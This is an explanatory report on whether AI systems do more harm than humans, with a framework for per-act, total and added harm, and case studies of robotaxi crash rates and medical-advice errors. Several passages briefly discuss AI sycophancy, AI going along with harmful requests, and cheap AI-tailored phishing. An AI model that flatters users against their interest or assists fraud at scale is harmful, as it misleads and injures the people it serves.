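# Whether AI systems could do more harm than humans in realistic scenarios

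## The claim that AI only repeats human misconduct, and how to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems give medical advice, drive taxis, write software and take part in weapons targeting, and they sometimes do harm in each role. People have long done similar harm. Doctors miss diagnoses, drivers kill pedestrians, criminals break into computers and soldiers shoot civilians. Some writers conclude that an AI system that does the same adds nothing new. Others reply that a system no worse than a person in any single act can still do more damage, because it acts far more often, acts faster, or runs as thousands of identical copies.

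*AI misbehaviour* here means a harmful act by an AI system, whether it makes an error, obeys a harmful request or does something nobody asked for. The *human baseline* is the harm people cause when they do the same task under comparable conditions. Many of these AI systems are *large language models*, programs that developers train on text and that can answer questions and write. Chatbots and most *AI agents* use them. AI agents take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages, with little supervision. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

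This report calls a harm *realistic* if it falls short of civilisational collapse and either has already happened or requires no abilities beyond those of present systems. Comparing AI with people does not depend on human extinction or a machine takeover, the subjects of much writing on AI risk.

### The claim and its holders

The strongest version of the claim is that every realistic AI harm has a human counterpart, that humans cause far more harm, and that critics hold AI to a standard they do not apply to people.

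The fullest defence comes from Cerf and Waytz (2023), in *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*. Cerf and Waytz, a neuroscientist and a professor of management, go through common fears about AI and point to people already doing the same things. On misinformation, they cite a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, in which false news spread faster than true news because of humans rather than bots. On computer security, they cite an IBM finding that human error causes 95 percent of breaches. They argue that bias is easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. For example, once researchers discovered that a health-risk score underrated the illness of Black patients, they could readily correct it. Cerf and Waytz urge readers to take the dangers of AI seriously, but argue that people should ask whether AI is better than humans at a task, not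 whether it is perfect.

Coker (2026), in *Bad Criticism of LLMs (not AI)*, applies similar reasoning to deaths. Wikipedia's list of deaths linked to chatbots had 16 entries from 2023 to February 2026. Australia, with less than 0.4 percent of the world's population and a fairly low homicide rate, had 308 homicide victims in 2003–2004 alone. Coker thinks governments should address common causes of death before very rare ones. Coker also argues that school is a bigger factor in child suicide than chatbots, citing the American rate, which is lowest in July, when schools are closed.

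Miessler (2025) makes the charge of a double standard most bluntly, in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*. Critics complain that a language model gives different answers to the same question. Miessler replies that 100 security experts would also disagree about how to assess one target, and that a single expert who repeated the job ten times over some months would reach different conclusions. Miessler is discussing erratic or poor output rather than harm, but RealClearBooks' *Transcending Technopessimism* (2023) makes the same argument about harm, saying that an alarming headline about AI becomes mundane if a human takes the AI's place in the story.

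The toll figures do not compare how often a person and a machine do harm when each performs the same act. As long as people perform nearly all the acts, they will cause nearly all the harm. Cerf and Waytz also attribute 98 percent of American road accidents to human error, but humans drove nearly all the cars. Their Twitter data stop in 2017, years before the public could ask a chatbot to write a false story. Coker's list of 16 has a different weakness, because it includes only deaths that somebody noticed, connected to a chatbot and wrote up.

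Coker also concedes that cheap text generation will make fraud a serious problem, because lower costs make poorer victims worth a scammer's time. Coker counts *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or good advice, among the good arguments against AI. Coker adds that luck and skill may get a person through life without a serious car crash, but they won't let anyone escape the effects of AI.

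### Whether people judge machines more harshly

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) tested the double standard experimentally. They showed 5,904 people in the United States short stories about harmful, unfair or offensive acts. They randomly assigned readers to see either a human or a machine as the actor and kept the rest of the story the same, so any systematic difference in the ratings came from who had acted.

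In one story, a tsunami approaches a town of 10,000, and either a politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half the town for certain and trying to evacuate everyone with a 50 percent chance of success. When the evacuation failed, readers rated the politician much more favourably than the algorithm and considered the same choice more harmful when the algorithm made it. When the decision-maker took the safe option, the ratings hardly differed. Similarly, when a vehicle swerved to avoid a falling tree and seriously injured a pedestrian, readers considered the accident more harmful if no human was driving.

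In other stories, however, readers were slightly harder on a human songwriter who plagiarised than on an AI that did so, and harder on humans than on machines for biased hiring or admissions decisions. A statistical model of all the stories accounts for much of this pattern. Readers judged machines mainly by the harm done, and judged humans by harm and intention multiplied together. Hidalgo summarises this in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* as "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes."

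The double standard exists, at least among Americans surveyed about accidents that injured people. Hidalgo and colleagues describe how people judge and deliberately take no position on how they should. Intention matters when assigning blame, but arguably not when comparing harm, because the pedestrian's injuries are the same whatever the driver intended. On that view, the respondents judged the machine correctly and the human too leniently. Correcting the double standard would then mean counting human harm more strictly, which would leave the estimate of harm from AI unchanged.

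*The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports a related asymmetry. When one AI assistant behaved immorally, participants thought worse of AIs in general. When a human assistant did so, they thought worse of human assistants but not of humans in general. Judging all AIs by one assistant seems unfair to systems from other developers. It is less clearly unfair to other copies of the assistant that misbehaved, since copies running the same model or software can all make the same mistake, a *shared error*. One copy's failure is then evidence about every copy, whereas a patient learns little about other doctors from one doctor's mistake.

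### Carlini's reply: cheap wrongs at scale

*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) accepts that AI harms have human counterparts, but argues that familiar wrongs do more harm when they become cheap to commit. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote the essay in the week between jobs at Google and Anthropic. One of his examples is phishing, in which a fraudster's message tricks the reader into handing over money or a password. A message tailored to its victim works much better than a mass mailing, but a human fraudster needs hours or days to research each target. The cost of that labour has limited tailored phishing to wealthy targets. A language model can do the research and hold the conversation at a tiny fraction of the cost, and Carlini estimates that models became a hundred times cheaper in three years.

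Carlini expects honest mistakes to follow the same pattern. Firms will deploy systems in jobs beyond their abilities because the systems are cheap and always available, and each error will be small. Carlini worries less about one failure that costs billions than about a billion dollars in losses spread over a few hundred million people, none of whom loses enough to complain. Carlini also worries about mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each reader, unemployment and the concentration of power among those who own obedient machines.

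Carlini places all of these harms on a single spectrum that ends in human extinction, ordered by how capable the systems would have to be to cause them. Carlini considers extinction less likely than the nearer harms and thinks it would come after them, so would start by persuading people of the nearer harms and building safeguards against those. Carlini sees two ways this could go wrong. AI might pass from ordinary to superhuman ability within days or weeks, before anyone learned from the early damage, or societies might suffer all of the nearer harms and get used to them.

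A reader can reject the most extreme harms and still accept the argument about phishing, which depends on costs rather than anything that sounds like science fiction. The argument is weaker on benefits, which Carlini calls "very real" but does not weigh against the harms, reasoning that nobody has to prepare for them. That is reasonable for a warning, but without the comparison it cannot show that people end up worse off on balance.

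### Where the law puts catastrophe

A single large disaster falls between small, dispersed losses and extinction. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that laws in California and New York treat a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage.

The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) explicitly compares AI conduct with human conduct. What it covers includes anything an AI model does without meaningful human oversight that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The law also excludes harm from information that anyone could obtain in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which serves as a rough test of what the AI added.

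The definition covers only damage from a single incident, so Carlini's billion dollars, spread over millions of separate errors, would probably not qualify. Critics cited by CalMatters (2025) object more broadly that it omits disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm. The figures of 50 people and one billion dollars are therefore useful for marking severity but a poor guide to the total harm AI does.

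### The arithmetic of harm

Anterola and colleagues also supply a formula for expected harm. They devised it for deliberate misuse, where the acts are attempted attacks, but it fits errors equally well:

H = N × p × h

Here N is the number of acts, p the probability that an act does harm, and h the average severity of the harm. The product H is the *total harm*. The probability p corresponds to the *per-act rate*, harmful outcomes divided by acts, such as injuries per million miles or harmful answers per consultation. To find what AI contributes, Anterola and colleagues take each route to harm, subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI, and add up the differences:

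added harm = total harm with AI in use − total harm without it

AI can change any of the three factors independently. Low cost raises N. Obedience or sycophancy can raise p, if the system goes along with a request that a person would have refused or questioned. Speed can raise h, if the damage spreads before anybody intervenes. Shared errors fit the formula less well, because they may leave the average harm unchanged but concentrate it in occasional disasters separated by long quiet periods. This danger is called *tail risk*, the chance of a rare, very large loss, which an average can hide.

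Asking whether AI is worse than people can mean asking whether it is worse per act, whether it does more harm in total, or whether there is more harm than there would have been without it. Cerf and Waytz mostly mean the first when they ask whether AI is better than humans, while Coker compares totals. The claim that AI adds nothing new is about the third question, so neither a low per-act rate nor a low total can establish it.

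In an invented example, doctors give 1 million consultations a year, and 4 percent of these do harm. An AI system then replaces the doctors. Because it is free and available all night, it gives 10 million consultations a year, of which 1 percent do harm. The rate of harm falls by three quarters, but the number of harmful consultations rises from 40,000 to 100,000 a year.

| | Consultations | Harmful share | Harmful consultations |
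|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1,000,000 | 4% | 40,000 |
| AI system | 10,000,000 | 1% | 100,000 |

The AI is four times safer per act but does two and a half times as much harm in total, with 100,000 cases against the doctors' 40,000. Whether it adds harm overall depends on how many of the 9 million people who would never have seen a doctor would have come to harm without advice, perhaps by ignoring a serious symptom. If 3 percent would have, there would be 270,000 such cases without AI, plus the doctors' 40,000, so the AI prevents a net 210,000 harms. If none would have, the AI adds 60,000. The break-even point is two thirds of one percent, and auditing the AI's or the doctors' answers could not show whether the true percentage is above or below it.

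The example also assumes that all the harms are equally serious. If the AI's harmful answers were twice as serious on average as the other harms, the break-even share would rise to about 1.8 percent. Another assumption is that the AI and the doctors see similar patients. Most of the AI's 10 million patients might well have trivial complaints. If so, the 1 percent figure would make the AI look safer than it is, and a fair human baseline would have to come from doctors who saw similar patients.

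### Why incident counts cannot settle the matter

The public record of AI failures is the obvious source of real values, but the counts vary widely between collections. The AI Incident Database, an open collection with human editors, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gathers news stories automatically in many languages, logged 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. A gap that large reflects how each body searches more than how AI behaves.

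Neither collection counts harmless uses, so neither can provide a rate of harm per act. The rise from 233 to 362 could mean that AI systems got worse, or equally that they got better while the number of users grew even faster. The collections also don't include human failures at the same tasks, so their entries can't be compared with a human baseline.

The counts are also incomplete, and some kinds of harm are more likely to be missing than others. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm enters a public database only if somebody detects it, recognises AI as the cause and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. If, for illustration, each of those four steps caught half of the cases, one harm in sixteen would appear. A shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media gets through easily, as does a fatal crash under official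 investigation. Reports to the AI Incident Database are voluntary, as the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* points out, and a severity scale for single incidents cannot register harm that builds up across many events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, has similar trouble capturing emotional dependence and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce a discrete event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges that reliance on the press further skews the record towards large, English-speaking AI companies. The databases are therefore least likely to contain the dispersed losses that Carlini fears.

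Some researchers have tried to adjust incident counts for how much AI is used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with the growth in AI use and reports a falling ratio, which supports the defenders of AI on the question of harm per act. The result is tentative because public attention to AI generates more reports, while individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and nobody knows how far these biases cancel out. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses methods from epidemiology. It estimates exposure to convert incident counts into rates, and uses web search data to distinguish a real rise in risk from a burst of publicity.

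Causes are even harder to determine, because databases built on news articles lack the activity logs and system details that, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), an investigator would need. Mandatory reporting may provide better information about the most serious cases. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 the state must produce an anonymised summary every year.

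### What specialists expect

Researchers can still ask specialists about harms that have left little record. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years.

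The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The average estimate was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8 percent for false information. With practical and affordable countermeasures, the panel still put five risks above 10 percent and none below 5 percent.

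Catastrophe here meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The threshold for deaths is 20,000 times the one in the California statute, and the threshold for financial losses is 100 times the statute's.

There are good reasons to discount the percentages somewhat. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record. The panel also disagreed most sharply about extreme outcomes, while typical expectations clustered around a middle level, defined as 1 to 99 casualties or losses of 1 to 100 million dollars. Even heavily discounted, the percentages would leave a risk of extreme outcomes that no list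 of past incidents could have revealed.

The survey is less useful for estimating added harm, because participants rated the harm from each AI risk without subtracting the harm people would have done anyway. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues assume a baseline of roughly 500 billion dollars a year without AI. AI-assisted attacks that cost 100 billion dollars over five years would count as a catastrophe in the survey, but would equal only 4 percent of what cybercrime would have cost without AI over the same period.

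## Driving: crash rates of robotaxis and of human drivers

Driving has the best-measured human baseline of any task that both AI systems and people now do. American police record crashes, and government agencies estimate how many miles people drive. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has also required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. Researchers can therefore estimate a per-act crash rate for both kinds of driver, counting each mile driven as one act.

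Most of the evidence on *robotaxis*, cars that carry passengers without a human driver, comes from one operator, Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

### Building a fair comparison

Raw crash counts make robotaxis look worse than they are. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas, and they often don't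 report even those crashes. NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

Waymo deals with this by comparing only injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments, which both sets of records should contain. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to make up for the missing 32 percent. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

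Where the driving takes place affects the comparison as much as how a crash is defined. Waymo takes its human data from the counties where its cars operate, and leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. It then weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of the fleet's miles driven there, so a district with 30 percent of those miles would count for 30 percent of the benchmark. The resulting human injury rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a national average would not represent either city well.

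Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers can also be in different units. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a robotaxi company usually counts only its own car. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower number would make it look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

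### Waymo's results

The table gives Waymo's rates through June 2026. The last two columns convert them into approximate counts over the 271.3 million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Expected from human drivers | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 1,020 | 180 |
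| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 440 | 80 |

These counts include every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone inside or outside the car. The results were similar three months earlier, when Waymo had reported 220.6 million miles, with 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles against 0.23 for human drivers, and 0.71 injury crashes against 3.91. At the human rate, about 50 serious-injury crashes would be expected over that distance, and Waymo had the same 3 as in the later data.

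Chance cannot explain the gap, even though three is a small number. With different luck, a fleet that had three such crashes might have had anywhere from one to nine, and even nine would be about 85 percent below the human figure. The count could still rise a little, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, another driver probably ran into the back of the robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues judged 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes serious enough to be reported to the police, and the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of them.

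Without the correction for unreported human crashes, human drivers' injury rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent.

### Independent checks

Waymo supplies the mileage data, and its employees wrote the main studies behind these figures. Quartz reports that critics therefore want more independent evaluation. It also reports that analysts point to the small number of severe crashes and to the fact that the cars drive only on city streets mapped in advance.

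The study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, addresses part of the criticism. They handled the reporting problem without correcting the human figures. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and discarded those that were not real crashes on public roads under automated control. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent.

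By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower for all crashes and 81 percent lower for injury crashes. The researchers did not consider the Waymo the main cause of 54 of the 64 crashes.

Waymo's advantage was smallest in San Francisco, where it had only 35 percent fewer crashes. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. Another likely reason is that Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, while the human figures came from a wider region that includes Oakland and other nearby areas. The choice of area has a large effect. Waymo's weighted benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues report 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains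 less than half of that gap. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was about 76 percent below even the lower figure, though this is based on five crashes.

Waymo's injury figures are also lower because many of its cars have nobody inside to be hurt. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the crashed Waymos were empty. Of the 64 crashes, 21 caused or may have caused an injury. If the empty cars' crashes had done so as often as the occupied cars' crashes, there would have been about 29 such crashes. That is roughly 0.6 per million miles, which is still a third of the human rate by the same definition.

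The IIHS study is not fully independent, because it relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Companies are not always candid about crashes. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reached a settlement with NHTSA after failing to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. But mileage errors alone could hardly reverse the result, since Waymo would have to have driven less than a third of the miles it reports for the IIHS figures to show it doing worse than human drivers.

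Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. Over the first 3.8 million miles, according to Waymo, its cars had 76 percent fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. A second study covered 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. This is useful corroboration, but Waymo staff were among the authors. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones.

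### Which human driver?

The average crash rate of human drivers includes those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that comparing robotaxis with this average tests them against how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive. They consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe".

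Whether robotaxis add harm depends on how they compare with whoever would have driven instead. On many trips that would be a ride-hailing driver, who is probably sober and experienced, and on others a passenger going home from a bar. Some months before the IIHS study appeared, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), similarly objected that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo concedes that it has no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxi drivers, and that nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk.

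Sober and attentive drivers are certainly safer than average, but to match Waymo they would need to have injury crashes at about 18 percent of the average human rate and serious-injury crashes at about 5 percent. A difference that large would be surprising. Better cars do not explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers either. The second Swiss Re study also used a tougher baseline, human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

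### Why the data say little about deaths

Human drivers have few fatal crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving away from freeways, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The number of deaths would probably be lower, since the count includes both cars in a fatal two-car collision.

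Six expected fatal crashes are too few for a firm comparison, because drivers with exactly the average human rate could easily have had as few as two or as many as eleven over that distance. The IIHS researchers found no fatal Waymo crash up to the end of 2024, but human drivers would have had only about one on average over the same 50 million miles, and none about a third of the time. Over the longer period, Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. A fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

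Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths. Instead, it offers a simulation of its software in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The low rate of serious injuries is better evidence because it comes from real roads, and serious injuries and deaths tend to have similar causes. But it does not rule out a rare kind of failure that kills people without first causing many injuries.

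### Tesla and other operators

No other company's record supports as good a comparison with human drivers as Waymo's. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise vehicles, 38 of them in 2023, the year Cruise withdrew its cars from the road. They also found ten for Zoox, another robotaxi developer. Without mileage data, they could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

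Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with a human safety monitor in each car. It reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts the robotaxis' crash rate at up to eight times the human rate, counting only police-reported crashes for humans (one every 500,000 miles). Including unreported minor collisions raises the human rate to about one every 200,000 miles and lowers the ratio to about 3.5. The monitors may have prevented other crashes, in which case the software would have crashed more often without them.

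Tesla removed the monitors from some cars in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, including nine in August. That is about one crash every 83,000 miles, or about 2.4 times the human rate on EVXL's more generous baseline. Motorhead, a newsletter writer and critic of Tesla, takes the crash data from NHTSA's records.

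That estimate is much less reliable than Waymo's. In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported Tesla's claim of just over 380,000 driverless miles, so most of the 2 million would have to date from the following ten weeks. Tesla claimed zero "notable" incidents, but Motorhead's data show three driverless crashes a month from May to July. In three of the 24 cases, a human operator was steering the car remotely at the time. Motorhead mentions only one driverless crash with an injury, whereas human drivers would have had about three over the same distance at the IIHS rate. Tesla's cars may have many minor crashes without injuring more people than human drivers do, but 2 million miles are too few to show this.

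Crashes of Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, illustrate why severity matters. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the vehicle's first two months of service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of them happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour. The two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver aboard.

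Waymo's advantage over Tesla is probably larger than their raw crash rates indicate. In autumn 2025 Electrek calculated one reported crash every 98,600 miles for Waymo and one every 62,500 for Tesla with monitors. But most of Waymo's reports date from the years when companies had to report nearly every contact, whereas Tesla's service started just after NHTSA raised the threshold. To confirm the difference, researchers would have to classify Tesla's crashes as the IIHS team classified Waymo's, but Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was then withholding its crash descriptions as confidential business information.

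A small early sample can also make robotaxis look more dangerous than they are. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly above the human rate in the IIHS study, but it was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reported an injury rate 84 percent below its human benchmark. A crash rate describes particular software in particular places, and Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their results to other companies or even to cities that Waymo has not yet entered.

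### Should cities wait for better cars?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect automated cars would lead to more deaths. In their model, allowing automated cars on the road when they were only slightly safer than the average driver prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo cites their work to defend expanding now. GHSA, the state safety officials' association, makes a related complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the harm that human drivers cause.

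As a hypothetical example, suppose that human drivers kill 10,000 people a year in a country, and that automated cars could take over a fifth of the driving. Cars 10 percent safer than human drivers would save 200 lives a year. Cars 90 percent safer would save 1,800 a year, but developers would need ten years to build them. If the country used the 10 percent safer cars in the meantime, it would save 2,000 lives over the decade and still get the better cars at the end.

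One reply is that early crashes may cause a public backlash that delays the better cars. In this example, a 15-month delay would cancel the whole gain. Teoh and colleagues attribute the end of two driverless programmes, Uber's and Cruise's, to single crashes. In Uber's case, a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. But early use could speed up development by giving engineers more experience to learn from.

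Researchers would also struggle to show that a car is slightly safer than a human driver. To distinguish a 10 percent reduction in fatal crashes from luck, they would need the cars to drive a distance over which human drivers would have nearly 400 fatal crashes. At the rate in the IIHS data, that is about 17 billion miles, more than 60 times what Waymo has driven. Regulators would have to judge by injuries, or allow the cars on the road before knowing whether they save lives.

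Cheap and convenient robotaxis may also increase the amount of driving. Waymo replies that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80 percent before crashes increased, but the effect depends on what the robotaxi miles replace. A robotaxi mile prevents injuries if it replaces a human-driven mile, but may add some if it replaces a train ride or a walk, or if the car is driving empty to a customer. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so they reduce injury crashes overall as long as at least 18 percent of their miles replace human driving. That seems very likely at present. For a fleet only 10 percent safer than human drivers, at least 90 percent of miles would have to replace human driving, so a modest amount of extra traffic would cancel the benefit.

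Some critics think the average driver is the wrong standard. A Streetsblog headline calls the human safety bar "way too low", and cities have other ways to reduce deaths, such as lower speed limits and safer street design. Waymo replies that a city can adopt both these measures and robotaxis. Neither position justifies keeping Waymo's current cars off the streets where they have been tested, because on injuries they are well past the stage Kalra and Groves had in mind, when cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. This argument does not yet apply to Tesla, because it covers only cars that are already safer than the people they replace.

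## Medical advice: errors by chatbots and by doctors

Medicine has no equivalent of the police crash report, and a doctor who misses a diagnosis may never hear about it because the patient recovers anyway or goes to someone else. The human baseline is therefore much less certain for medical advice than for driving. Most of the evidence about AI comes from experiments in which models and people work on the same written cases.

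### How often doctors misdiagnose

The neurologist David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that 5.7 percent of visits to American emergency departments involve a diagnostic error, and that 0.3 percent lead to serious, preventable harm such as disability or death. *Framing diagnostic error* gives the first figure as 7 million patients a year, which would put the number seriously harmed at roughly 370,000. *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* cites a similar, older estimate for outpatients of 5.08 percent, or about 12 million American adults a year. Rates on hospital wards may be higher. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reviewed the records of 347 patients and found diagnostic errors in 52 (15 percent), five of whom suffered major harm.

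All of these figures are rough. *Framing diagnostic error* also cites estimates as low as 40,000 diagnostic errors a year in the United States, compared with the 7 million and 12 million above. Some researchers rely on autopsies, which cover only patients who died. Others ask experts to review records, but a reviewer who knows how a case ended may find a missed sign more obvious than it was at the time. According to *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, studies put the error rate between 5 and 20 percent. Rates also differ between illnesses, with doctors missing about 2 percent of heart attacks but 62 percent of spinal abscesses.

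Most errors do no lasting damage. In the emergency-department estimate, only about one error in 19 led to serious harm. Studies of AI usually assess only the potential harm of the advice, so their figures will tend to look worse than doctors' rates of actual harm, even where the advice is equally good.

### The same cases for models and doctors

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started from 100 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, and changed details to keep the patients anonymous. They drew up 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each action for how appropriate it was and how much harm would result from wrongly taking it or leaving it out. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

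In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted dangerously to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the safest models in the first round of testing, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Wu and colleagues use Gemini's answer as their example of a weaker one.

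That first round, published in December 2025, covered 31 models. The worst made at least one severe error in 22 percent of cases, and the best in about 9 percent. In mid-2026, Wu and colleagues published results for 20 models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Their severe error rates ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Patients and doctors will find these hard to spot, because an incomplete answer can look like a complete one. A reference system that always recommended doing nothing made a severe error in 37 percent of cases, more than any of the models.

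Ten internal-medicine doctors also answered 30 of the cases in the first round. They could search the internet and medical references, but could not use AI. Whether AI gave safer advice than the doctors depended on the model. On a safety score out of 100, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the doctors, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower.

The ten doctors were at a disadvantage because a generalist had already found these cases difficult enough to refer to a specialist, and they could not refer them. Their scores measure how well generalists do without help, which is a fair baseline where specialists are scarce but too low where they are readily available.

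The models' error rates do not predict how often patients would be injured, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating them as rates of harm in real clinics. The grading software often counts a step as omitted if the model implied it without stating it, and the rates assume that somebody carries out the plan exactly as written.

Patients' own questions are usually simpler than these. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites results from Draelos and colleagues, who put 222 patient questions to four models and judged 5 to 13 percent of the answers unsafe. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, both from 2024.

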